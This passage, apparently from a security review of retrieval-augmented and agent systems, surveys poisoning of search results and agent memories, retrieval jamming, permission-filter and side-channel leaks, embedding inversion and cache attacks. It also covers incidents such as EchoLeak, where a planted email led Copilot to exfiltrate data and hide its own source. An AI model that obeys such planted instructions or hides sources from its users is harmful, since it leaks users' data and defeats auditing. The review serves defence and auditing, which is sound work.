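The first row overstates the attack's effect. In the HotpotQA test with one poisoned text, 14 of the 60 answers already contained the false answer before the attack. Some answers may also mention the false answer only to reject it. A second model judged that a single poisoned text led the system to endorse the false answer on 35 questions from HotpotQA and 42 from Natural Questions. It classed another nine HotpotQA answers as uncertain. Its definite verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 64 of 69 answers.

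Zou and colleagues had used the same word matching and found that it agreed well with their own reading of the answers. Both findings are plausible, because when a model is given only five false texts, nothing in its input contradicts their claim, whereas when it is also given true texts, its answer may cover the conflict.

The last row measures influence directly. With five poisoned texts on Natural Questions, at least one was enough by itself to produce the false answer in 91 of 92 cases. An auditor who removed such texts one at a time might see no change, as with B and C. Dahal and Xiong also looked for poisoned texts that work only in combination with a genuine one, which would fall outside the generation condition as Zou and colleagues wrote it. They found seven in 311 attempts, and none with a 70-billion-parameter model.

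Poisoning can succeed even in a very large collection. Zou and colleagues repeated their test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. However, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction by J. Lin in which the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The results may differ because of how closely the poisoned texts matched the questions. A near-perfect match can outrank millions of passages, while a looser match falls in the ranking as relevant genuine texts accumulate.

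The attacker doesn't need to know the retriever either. Adjusting S to the retriever gave success rates of 97%, 94% and 90% with PaLM 2, no better than using the question's wording. Knowing the question's wording in advance does help. When GPT-4 reworded the MS MARCO questions before the search, the poisoned share of the results fell from 89% to 70%, and the success rate fell from 91% to 79%.

Most of these tests also use short texts that enter the collection whole. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks lose much of their effect once software splits documents into chunks, as real systems do. Splitting may separate the false answer from the words that match the question, so the chunk that ranks high no longer contains the false answer.

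### Newer models with true evidence in the input

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) gave the attacker a harder task, with one poisoned text among ten results and GPT-5-mini as the model. Of the 3,452 Natural Questions, Korn kept 921, all questions for which the search had returned a passage with the true answer before the attack. Korn compared two kinds of poisoned text. One was a plain false passage, and the other began with the question's wording and then claimed that sources giving the true answer were out of date.

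| | Plain false passage | Text discrediting other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned the text | 61.5% | About 100% |
| Single search: false answer, all questions | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Single search: false answer when text retrieved | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| Agent: false answer, all questions | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Agent: false answer when text retrieved | 17.1% | 45.9% |

If a text can mislead the model only after a search returns it, then

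P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(misled | retrieved)

For the plain passage and a single search, this gives 0.615 × 0.521, or 32%, close to the measured 32.8%. The second text succeeded 50 percentage points more often. Better retrieval explains 18 of those points, and the text's content explains the other 32, because the gap was 32 points on questions where the search returned both texts.

Attacks therefore still succeeded at high rates against a newer model and when true evidence was present, at least in systems that search once. The second attack's originally reported success rate on Natural Questions was 95%. Korn's choice of questions probably lowered his figure, because an attacker should do better where no true passage competes. Most poisoning tests use short factual questions because they are easy to score, but this raises success rates. Korn found that questions with short factual answers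 were the most vulnerable, while longer answers with several parts more often survived.

An attack's success also depends on the model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to separate GPT-5.3 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the gap to Llama 4 is large. The attack needs two documents that do harm only together. Vector search returned both in 38% of attempts, and hybrid search, which typically adds keyword matching, never did. A test that gave both documents directly to the model would miss how often search fails to return them together.

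### Agents that search repeatedly

The agent in Korn's table used the same model but could reword its query and search again. Attacks on the agent succeeded about half as often as attacks on the single search, or less. Korn suggests that the extra searches work like a vote because they retrieve more genuine passages to weigh against the false one. When the stronger text did mislead the agent, 63% of the wrong answers repeated the text's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% for the single search. An agent also gave the attacker's answer less often in the original PoisonedRAG tests, on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions.

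*SoK* (2026), a review of agentic retrieval, argues that repeated searching compounds the risk because each search is another chance to retrieve a poisoned text. More searches do increase exposure. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three agents that run many web searches and write a report. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one publicly editable page. Their software altered the results before they reached the agent, so the live web was unchanged.

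The altered snippet reached STORM, which retrieved 28.4 pages per question, in 76.2% of runs, and OmniThink, which retrieved only 5.9, in 57.4%. It reached the third agent, Co-STORM, in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Whenever the snippet reached Co-STORM, the final report cited the page, even if it didn't name the product or business. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so the rates at which the snippet reached the agents probably apply more widely than the rates at which it misled them.

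Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They gave ten search agents 120 shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 genuine web pages mixed with 770 pages about made-up brands, then counted how often the agents recommended a fake brand. In runs where it had come across one, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended it 29.7% of the time when the pages merely asserted the brand's merits, and 51.6% of the time when they added ratings, certifications and apparent user reports. For GPT-5.6 the figures were 33.3% and 46.8%. A warning about unreliable evidence lowered Claude's rates to 17.2% and 33.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.6's.

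These rates count even a lukewarm "worth considering" as a success. The test also gives the agent little to contradict the false claim, because people writing genuine pages have no reason to mention that a made-up brand doesn't exist. The agent can still look for independent evidence, but it found any in only about 2% of runs without the warning and about 17% with it.

Bi and colleagues compared repeated searching with a single batch of results on two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Repeated searching led to fewer recommendations of fake brands in all four comparisons, even when they counted only questions where both versions had encountered poisoned texts. Together with Korn's results, this suggests that agents that search repeatedly encounter more poisoned texts but are less likely to be influenced by each one.

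Attacks designed for agents can recover much of this loss. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tried PoisonedRAG-style texts on two kinds of agent, with two models each and three sets of questions, and the attacker's reply appeared in 0% to 10% of cases. They then used a chain of documents. The first leads the agent to search for an obscure subject that only the attacker has written about, later ones prompt further searches, and the last supplies the reply. The chain succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases. Putting the same content in a single document worked much less well, with success falling from 39% to 12% for one agent on HotpotQA.

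Their attacker wanted a harmful reply unrelated to the question. A model is more likely to reject this than a plausible wrong answer, so the rates are not comparable with Korn's. Failed attacks also caused errors. With one model on HotpotQA, the PoisonedRAG-style texts produced the attacker's reply in only 8% of cases, but correct answers fell from 68% to 44%. An audit that checks only for the attacker's intended reply would miss these errors.

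### Poisoned memories

To poison an agent's memory, an attacker first has to get a text into it, which adds a step to the calculation:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(misled | retrieved)

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark covering five memory systems, separately measures insertion, retrieval and the effect on later tasks. It also distinguishes an original poisoned entry that persists from content that spreads into later entries.

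AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker can write directly to the memory or knowledge base, as *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out. The attacker's entries have embeddings that cluster around a trigger phrase, and a search returns them when the query contains that phrase. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, while *SMSR* (2026) reports an end-to-end rate of 62.6%. The two figures probably measure different stages of the attack. If so, the lower one better indicates how often an agent does what the attacker wants.

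In MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker only needs to converse with the agent. The attacker's requests lead the agent to produce a misleading line of reasoning and save it as an example of past work. When another user later makes a similar request, the agent retrieves that example and follows it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that 98.2% of attempts got the entry into memory and that the attack succeeded in 76.8% of cases on average. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, so giving each user a separate one would block it. Filtering by tenant would not block it if both users work for the same company.

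Later work suggests MINJA's success rate depends heavily on the setting. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the original tests largely used idealised conditions. When *MemPoison* (2026) repeated MINJA on three agents with the same memory mechanism, one measure of success ranged from 6% to 45%. *SMSR* cites work by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues in which legitimate memories already in the store made the attack less successful, presumably because they competed for the same places in the retrieval results. The payments agent would therefore be most at risk early on, when it has few notes about a supplier.

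The text can also enter memory through a web page or another tool result. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier test of this route, Zombie Agents, in which the agent had to save the same text hundreds of times before the attack worked. Software that discards duplicates would have stopped the attack.

### Texts that stop the system from answering

Retrieval jamming is an attack meant to stop a system from answering rather than make it give a false answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed on several models that a single "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer a particular question. The generation condition is therefore met when the model declines to answer after reading the document. One version of the attack improves the blocker by repeatedly querying the target system and needs no access to its internals.

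The documents this version produces are easy to detect, and each one targets a particular question. It remained an open question whether one blocker could cover a whole class of questions, or whether a blocker prepared for a collection would still work after that collection changed.

### What a retrieval record would show

The table lists the traces each attack should leave in a record as complete as the one for the payment. The entries follow from how the attacks work, not from tests of whether auditors notice them.

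| Attack | What the record would show | What would look normal |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Several new texts with the same claim, close to the query's wording, in the top places | The user, tenant, filter and high scores |
| Text discrediting other sources | One result that contradicts the others and calls them outdated | A fluent text that seems more current |
| Altered public page | A passage absent from earlier copies of the page | The web address and the rest of the page |
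| Chain of documents | Queries that move away from the user's request, each using terms from the last result | Each search considered alone |
| AgentPoison | The same entries returned whenever an odd phrase is in the query | Every search without the phrase |
| MINJA | A memory entry that dates from another user's conversation | An entry written by the agent itself, under the right tenant |
| Jamming | A refusal although the true text was in the input | An ordinary "I don't know" |

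The exact query matters most for AgentPoison, because the trigger may be missing if the log contains only a cleaned-up version of the user's wording. An auditor who repeats the search without the trigger will get only legitimate entries. For the altered page, the auditor also needs an older copy to compare with the text the search returned.

The clearest evidence of a MINJA attack is in the earlier conversation that produced the note. An auditor can find that conversation only through the record of the note's creation. If the agent has since rewritten the note, a search for exact copies of the original will miss the new version.

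Auditors may miss jamming, because a refusal involves no payment or data leak. A company could look for questions that the system used to answer and now refuses, then rerun them without the newly retrieved texts. If the attacker refined the blocker by querying the system, the log may contain a burst of near-identical questions from one account.

*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes a harder case, in which an attacker gives the agent several individually harmless tasks that leave memories which cause harm only in combination. An auditor who examines the retrieved entries one by one will find nothing wrong, so the record has to keep track of which entries the model received together.

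## Experiments on data leaking through retrieval and embeddings

Retrieval can do harm even when every text in the store is genuine. In the payments case, D is another company's note on the same supplier. It may be accurate, but a user at the paying company has no right to read it. That user may also learn something about D without reading it, from the search results, response times or embeddings.

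### Searches that cross a permission boundary

A secure search returns only texts that are both relevant and permitted. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a text d as

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where q is the query, θ is a minimum relevance, u is the user and P is the permission rule. Ordinary retrieval checks only the first half.

In one experiment, researchers built a store with 100 documents for each of three invented tenants, then had users ask 300 questions about another tenant's subject. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of the questions brought back at least one forbidden chunk, and with a filter, none did. The high rate without a filter is roughly what one should expect, because the best matches for a question about engineering are the engineering tenant's documents, and it is not an estimate of how often real systems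 leak.

The finding of zero forbidden retrievals is more informative, because another 90 questions that tried to override the system's instructions or impersonate someone with more rights also retrieved nothing forbidden. The filter is based on the user's verified identity, so the wording of a question can't switch it off. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. The result holds only if users can't bypass the filter. When the user's own software was responsible for calling the filtered search, a modified copy could call the unfiltered one instead.

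A filter can also work for most requests and fail for a few. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in application code that filters results, and two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked another tenant's data. None did when the database applied the filter. The 0.2% rate rests on only two leaks and depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, but leaks this rare would be easy to miss. At that rate, a tester who tried 100 queries would see no leak 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰), while a system with a million daily searches would leak data about 2,000 times a day.

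*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a failure in a running memory service on 30 May 2026. The service divided each customer's agents into groups. An agent that knew a memory's identifier could fetch that memory directly, even if it belonged to another group and the agent's trust level should have prevented access. The code for direct fetches checked the customer but not the group. A fix followed the next day. Testing only the search function could have missed this failure, because the agent didn't need to search.

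With a good retrieval record, an auditor could find all of these failures by searching the whole log for entries where the user's tenant differs from a returned chunk's tenant. For this to work, the server must log direct fetches as well as searches, and it must copy each chunk's tenant from the store because the filter may have failed. The check will miss a chunk that received the wrong tenant label at ingestion.

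Even a perfect filter controls only what a search returns. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, points out that zero unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens when the user is authorised. Suppose an agent working for a document's owner reads the document, as it should, and saves a summary in a memory that several tenants share. No search has broken a rule, but the other tenants can now access the document's contents.

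### What a filter applied after ranking can reveal

In the payments case, filtering before ranking keeps D from affecting the results. Filtering afterwards removes D from a top three of D, B and C, so the user asks for three results and gets two. The user can then infer that a hidden text outranked every permitted text missing from the list. By naming one supplier after another and noting when a result goes missing, the user could work out which suppliers other customers have notes on. The software can fetch a replacement for D, but the extra work may slow the response. Scores can also reveal that D exists. If the software rescales them so that the best result gets 1, B appears with 0.86/0.88, or 0.98, and the user can see that something ranked above it.

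Fetching extra results also becomes impractical in a large store. If a tenant owns a share s of the chunks and all tenants' chunks are about equally relevant, the software has to fetch about k/s candidates to get k permitted ones. For k = 3 and a share of 1%, that is 300. If it fetches fewer, it can miss permitted chunks. Arceo and Narsing tested a search that fetched five times as many candidates as it needed to return and then filtered them. It found all of the top five permitted chunks in a store of 100 chunks, 10% of them in a store of 1,000, and 0.2% in a store of 50,000.

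Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that such side effects can expose whole records. They set up a hospital database in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, with a million invented patients. The attacker was a doctor whose permissions covered only one clinic. For speed, PostgreSQL may run the doctor's query on all patients first and check permissions on the matches afterwards, so

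total time ≈ time to run the query + time to check permission for each match

A query that matches a hidden patient takes slightly longer than one that matches nobody, although both return an empty list. The attacker uses this delay to check whether any social security number lies in the lower half of the possible range. Repeatedly halving the range leads to a single number in about 30 steps. With 40 million queries over two and a half hours, the attack recovered 99.99% of the million social security numbers. Trying every possible number would have taken two billion queries.

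The timing test's accuracy depends on how the database checks permissions. When each check had to look up the doctor's clinic in a second table, a single test was right every time on an otherwise idle server and 96% of the time at 95% load. With a simpler check, accuracy was 73% on the idle server and no better than guessing at high load.

Their second attack used relevance scores in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two systems for keyword search. These systems give a word more weight if fewer documents contain it, and they count hidden documents too. The weight of a word is

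ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a store holds 1,000 documents and the attacker adds one of them, containing a supplier's name. If no other document has the name, n is 1 and the weight is 6.50. If D also has it, n is 2 and the weight falls to 5.99, which lowers the score of the attacker's own document. Espiritu and Cash extended this older trick to the beginnings of words, so that an attacker can spell out an unknown word letter by letter. From 100 hidden documents, they recovered every indexed phrase of up to four words in about an hour, using six million queries.

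Neither attack used vector search. The timing attack would be harder against an agent, because the PostgreSQL queries took about a fifth of a millisecond each and the timing differences are probably far too small to notice when a model takes seconds to answer. The scoring attack is more relevant to RAG, because many systems combine vector search with keyword search, but it requires a user who can add documents and see exact scores.

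Their remedy for PostgreSQL is to put the clinic first in the index and rewrite the permission rule so that the database can use that index. With both changes, the query never touches another clinic's rows, and the attacker's accuracy fell to between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Either change alone left the attack fully accurate.

A retrieval record would show that the server applied the filter after ranking and returned two results for k = 3. It would also show an attack in progress, since a clerk would not send millions of queries that differ only in a number or a letter. But if the attacker bypasses the agent and queries the database directly, only the database's log will contain those queries.

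### Recovering text from embeddings

Someone who obtains a copy of the vector store may be able to learn what the documents contain without searching it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that access controls on a text do not protect its embedding, so an organisation that restricts access to its documents but not its vectors may still expose the documents' contents.

Embedding inversion works because an attacker can check a guess. The attacker embeds the guessed text with the same embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding. If φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding, the aim is to find the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). Trying every possible text would take far too long. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, therefore trained models to do the guessing, in a method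 called vec2text:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a model to produce each text from its embedding.
2. That model makes a first guess at the text behind the stolen embedding.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. A second model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats the correction, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

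Most of the success came from the corrections. On texts of 32 tokens, roughly 25 words, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction brought exact recovery to 41%, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised it to 92%. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated this test with the published models and got 94%. In a separate test on short clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of patients' full names.

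In November 2026, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes) applied the method to two current commercial embedding models. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 61% |
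| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 47% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts | 60–80 characters | 25% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | General prompts | 60–80 characters | 19% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General prompts | 60–80 characters | 11% |

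Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and kept one candidate per round. Under those conditions GTR-base, the model behind the 92%, did worse than both commercial models, so the lower rates in 2026 do not mean that newer embeddings are safer. The health-related prompts may have been easier because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…".

Longer texts are usually harder to recover exactly. For the same OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 61% to 8% when the texts grew from 32 tokens to about 81, though the reconstructions still had most of the words right. Short texts aren't always easier, though. When Seputis and colleagues used an attack model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens to recover 32-token texts, it succeeded on only 5%. A chunk of several hundred tokens would probably yield its subject and some names, but rarely its exact wording.

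The important question in the payments case is whether an attacker could recover D's account number. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure recovery of names or numbers separately. The closest evidence is a test by Seputis and colleagues on leaked passwords, each embedded alone. The better of two attack models recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones. An account number has no more meaning than a hard password, and in D it would be surrounded by other text, so exact recovery seems unlikely with this method. The supplier's name would be much easier to recover.

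Small changes to the embeddings can block the standard attack, vec2text. Morris and colleagues added random noise that lowered retrieval quality by about 2% and reduced a measure of word overlap with the original text to 13% of its earlier value. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, which reduced the overlap by between 24% and 68% across five datasets and hardly affected retrieval. But in both tests the attacker used a model trained on unaltered embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a model to remove the noise and then inverts the cleaned embeddings, so noise that stops vec2text may not stop an attacker who expects it.

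Newer attacks also need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no special training or leaked examples. An ordinary LLM proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them by querying the victim's embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which works without access to the embedding model. It learns to translate a collection of unknown embeddings into those of a familiar model, using only the general arrangement of the points. The translations were good enough to classify the hidden documents and infer sensitive attributes. This reveals less than recovering the text would, but it means that keeping the embedding model's name secret is weak protection.

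A retrieval record would not reveal any of this, because the attacker copies the store once, perhaps from a backup or a database left open to the internet, and does the rest elsewhere. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) points out that a database administrator can copy the index file without triggering the database's audit log. To detect the copy, an auditor would need access logs from the disk, cloud storage or backup system.

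The copy may also contain records that the company has deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a vector store, and then read all 500 embeddings from the index file. In a test on 98 biographies, vec2text recovered 25.5% of the people's names from deleted embeddings. Some of those could have been lucky guesses, so they also examined 50 deleted records with details that appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered such details from nine. If the company deletes D at its owner's request, searches will stop returning it, but someone with the index file may still be able to work out what it was about.

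### Testing whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or a good idea of what it says, and wants to know whether the company holds it. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) points out that confirming a document exists may itself be a breach, as with patient records or contracts. In the payments case, a competitor could learn that a company has a contract with a certain supplier.

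*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a RAG system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the document in question is in its collection. An attacker can therefore test for a document by asking several questions that only that document would answer and counting the correct replies. *E-MIA* (2026) uses exam-style questions of this kind and notes that an attacker can infer a document's presence even if the system never quotes from it. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* needs only five queries.

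The attacker may not need the exact text either. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, tested attackers who had only a paraphrase. The paper's two attacks, which submit the opening words of the text, often did better than three earlier methods. Combining answers from several prompts substantially reduced the leak from one of the two attacks.

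Filtering documents by permission before ranking them stops a user from testing whether another tenant's documents are present, because those documents can't affect the answer. It doesn't help where users are allowed to query a collection but not browse it, as with a public chatbot that answers from internal files.

The retrieval record would contain the evidence, but an auditor might not recognise it. If the document is in the store, the log will show five questions from one user that all retrieved it. A clerk asking a few follow-up questions would leave the same trace, and five queries are far too few to trigger an alarm based on volume.

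### Attacks on semantic caches

A semantic cache reuses saved answers, so it replies faster than the model, and that speed leaks information. In tests described in *Mirage* (2026), a cached answer arrived 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than one the model had to write. Unlike the database timings, this difference is large enough to measure from outside. A user who asks about a supplier and gets an instant reply can infer that someone else recently asked about the same supplier.

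An attacker who wants to know which supplier others are asking about has to try many names. *Mirage* detects this from two signs: a sweep through different names in otherwise similar questions, and a burst of questions that are close together in meaning. Delaying the fast answers when these signs appeared reduced the time difference to 5 milliseconds or less and the attacker's success to chance. The defence did not delay any harmless questions in two test workloads, one of reworded questions and one of varied topics. A clerk asking about each supplier on a list in turn would look more like an attacker than either workload does.

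A semantic cache can also serve the wrong answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) compares the cache's keys to hashes. Finding two texts with the same SHA-256 hash is practically impossible, but a semantic cache needs similar questions to share a key, so an attacker can write a question that gets the same key as a victim's. The cache saves the answer to the attacker's question and later gives it to the victim. The attack needed no access to the system's internals and replaced the victim's answer in 86% of cases.

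Stricter matching would prevent more of these collisions but would also make the cache less useful. *LaCache* (2026), a proposed defence, reduced the success rate of one kind of cache poisoning to zero, with about the same delay per question as an unprotected cache. That test used a different attack from the one that succeeded 86% of the time.

Caches can also bypass permission filtering. If several tenants share a cache, a user may receive an answer that the model wrote for another tenant from that tenant's documents. The system returns the cached answer without searching, so the filter never runs.

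A record that covers only searches would miss all of this. The harness has to log each cached answer separately, with the new question, the earlier question it matched, the tenant that asked the earlier question, and the run that produced the answer. An auditor could then see when one tenant received an answer produced for another, or when a question about one supplier matched a question about something else. The auditor could also use the logged new questions to detect a sweep through supplier names.

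### Leaks from the retrieval log

A retrieval log can leak the same information as the store. Saving each query's embedding instead of its text may not prevent this, because queries are short and inversion recovers short texts best if the attacker trains for that length. Elaasar and Lopes tested general prompts of 60 to 80 characters, about as long as a typical search query, and recovered a quarter of them exactly from OpenAI's embeddings. A log of query embeddings could therefore reveal which suppliers a company is paying or which illnesses its staff are asking about.

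An auditor usually gains little from a saved embedding. If the record contains the query's text and the version of the embedding model, the auditor can recompute it. But a provider may withdraw a commercial model, so a company that uses one may want to keep the embeddings, with access rules as strict as those for the queries.

A retrieval log can reveal what records are about even if it contains no texts or embeddings. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, studied stores that encrypt their vectors but do not hide which records each search returns. Records on similar subjects tend to be returned together, so an observer can group them and infer the categories of both the records and the queries. A retrieval log that lists only chunk identifiers contains the same pattern, so someone who obtains it and already knows what a few of the chunks are about can make a reasonable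 guess about the others.

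## Incidents and failures of record-keeping in deployed systems

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the hostile texts themselves and know what to look for. When an assistant in daily use retrieves such a text, the user may notice nothing, and an investigator has only the records that the product keeps. The best-documented cases are attacks that security researchers staged on real products to demonstrate a flaw. There is also evidence that outsiders have attempted real attacks, but less evidence of what those attempts achieved.

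### EchoLeak: a hostile email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's data, including their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history, so anyone who can email an employee can add text to what it searches. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, used this route in an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack.

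The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to address the employee, not the assistant, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put sensitive data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, without a click, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on.

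The attack worked only if a search returned the email, and the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. So the researchers wrote a long email with sections on different office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave. If the software split the email into chunks, each section could match a different question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and the files Copilot had retrieved.

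Aim Labs had a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). They call it the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to take data from an AI system in production, but the only known theft was Aim Labs' own test. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

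Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain which records Microsoft checked. An employee would have had little to report, because the answer would have looked normal apart from what might look like a broken image. The email could also include an instruction not to mention it, which kept it out of the sources Copilot listed. An auditor who treated that list as a retrieval record would have concluded that the answer came entirely from internal documents.

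A complete retrieval record would establish exposure by showing an email from outside the company in the same input as internal files. Influence would also be unusually easy to establish, because the answer would contain the attacker's web address, which would appear in the input only in that email. An auditor would hardly need to rerun the model without the email to confirm its influence.

Reddy and Gujral advise companies to log prompts, sources and outgoing traffic. They worked only from public accounts and didn't reproduce the attack, so they haven't tested whether such logs would be enough. Logs of outgoing traffic alone would probably not have been enough, since the employee's software sent its request to a Microsoft address that the company had good reason to trust.

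### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that consults many sources and writes a report. The attack began with an email containing instructions invisible to the reader. The agent, which had access to the user's Gmail, read the email, looked for sensitive data in the inbox, and visited a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests, but these were controlled and don't show that any attacker used the method.

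The agent visited the attacker's address from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's device monitoring might have no trace of the theft. The company could find the email by itself if it knew which one to look for, but it would need the provider's record of the agent's searches and page visits to learn what had happened.

### Attempts to plant memories

Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts by outsiders to poison AI assistants' memories, which its researchers found by analysing public web pages and signals from Defender, its security software. The attempts usually used a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which included an instruction meant to make the assistant favour that company in later conversations. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies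 in 14 industries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the effect as a permanent skewing of recommendations, but Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied. A count of prompts on websites is evidence only of attempts. It doesn't establish that any assistant saved the instruction, retrieved it later or changed a recommendation because of it.

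These attempts would also be hard to recognise in a retrieval record. The planted note comes from the victim's own conversation, rather than another user's as in MINJA, the laboratory attack on shared memories. The instruction is also in the victim's own message, so the note looks like a genuine preference. An auditor could tell the difference only if the harness had saved how each message arrived, including whether a link had filled it in.

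In all three cases, the customer and the provider would hold different parts of the evidence. The table is based on how the attacks work. Whether a provider keeps its part, and for how long, depends on the product.

| Case | What the customer could find | What only the provider could record |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The hostile email, unless someone deletes it | The texts Copilot retrieved and the model's complete input |
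| ShadowLeak | The hostile email | The agent's searches and the addresses it visited |
| Planted memory | The link in the browser's history, and the saved memory if the product displays it | The conversation that created the memory and each later retrieval |

### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

Customers see part of the provider's evidence through an audit log, and in 2025 a researcher found that Copilot's log was incomplete. Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring software, was using the log to test a new product on 4 July. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had read it.

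The gap appeared when Copilot's answer didn't link to the file. Users could cause this deliberately, but it also happened by chance, which is how Korman noticed it. Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The difference matters to an investigator because an event without the file's name still shows that the user was working with Copilot at that moment.

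Copilot's record was apparently based on the links in its answer instead of the files it had opened, which would explain the missing entry. If the harness recorded each file as it fetched it, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, the wording of the model's answer would not affect whether the file was recorded.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year before Korman, according to an update to Pistachio's article. The gap therefore existed while EchoLeak still worked. An email that told Copilot not to mention it might have been missing from the audit log as well as the list of sources, although Korman tested files, not emails. A customer who searched the audit log for signs of EchoLeak and found none would therefore have had only weak evidence that no attack had taken place.

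Korman reported the gap immediately and saw Copilot's behaviour change by 10 July. Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to assign a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the case as *Incident 1218*.

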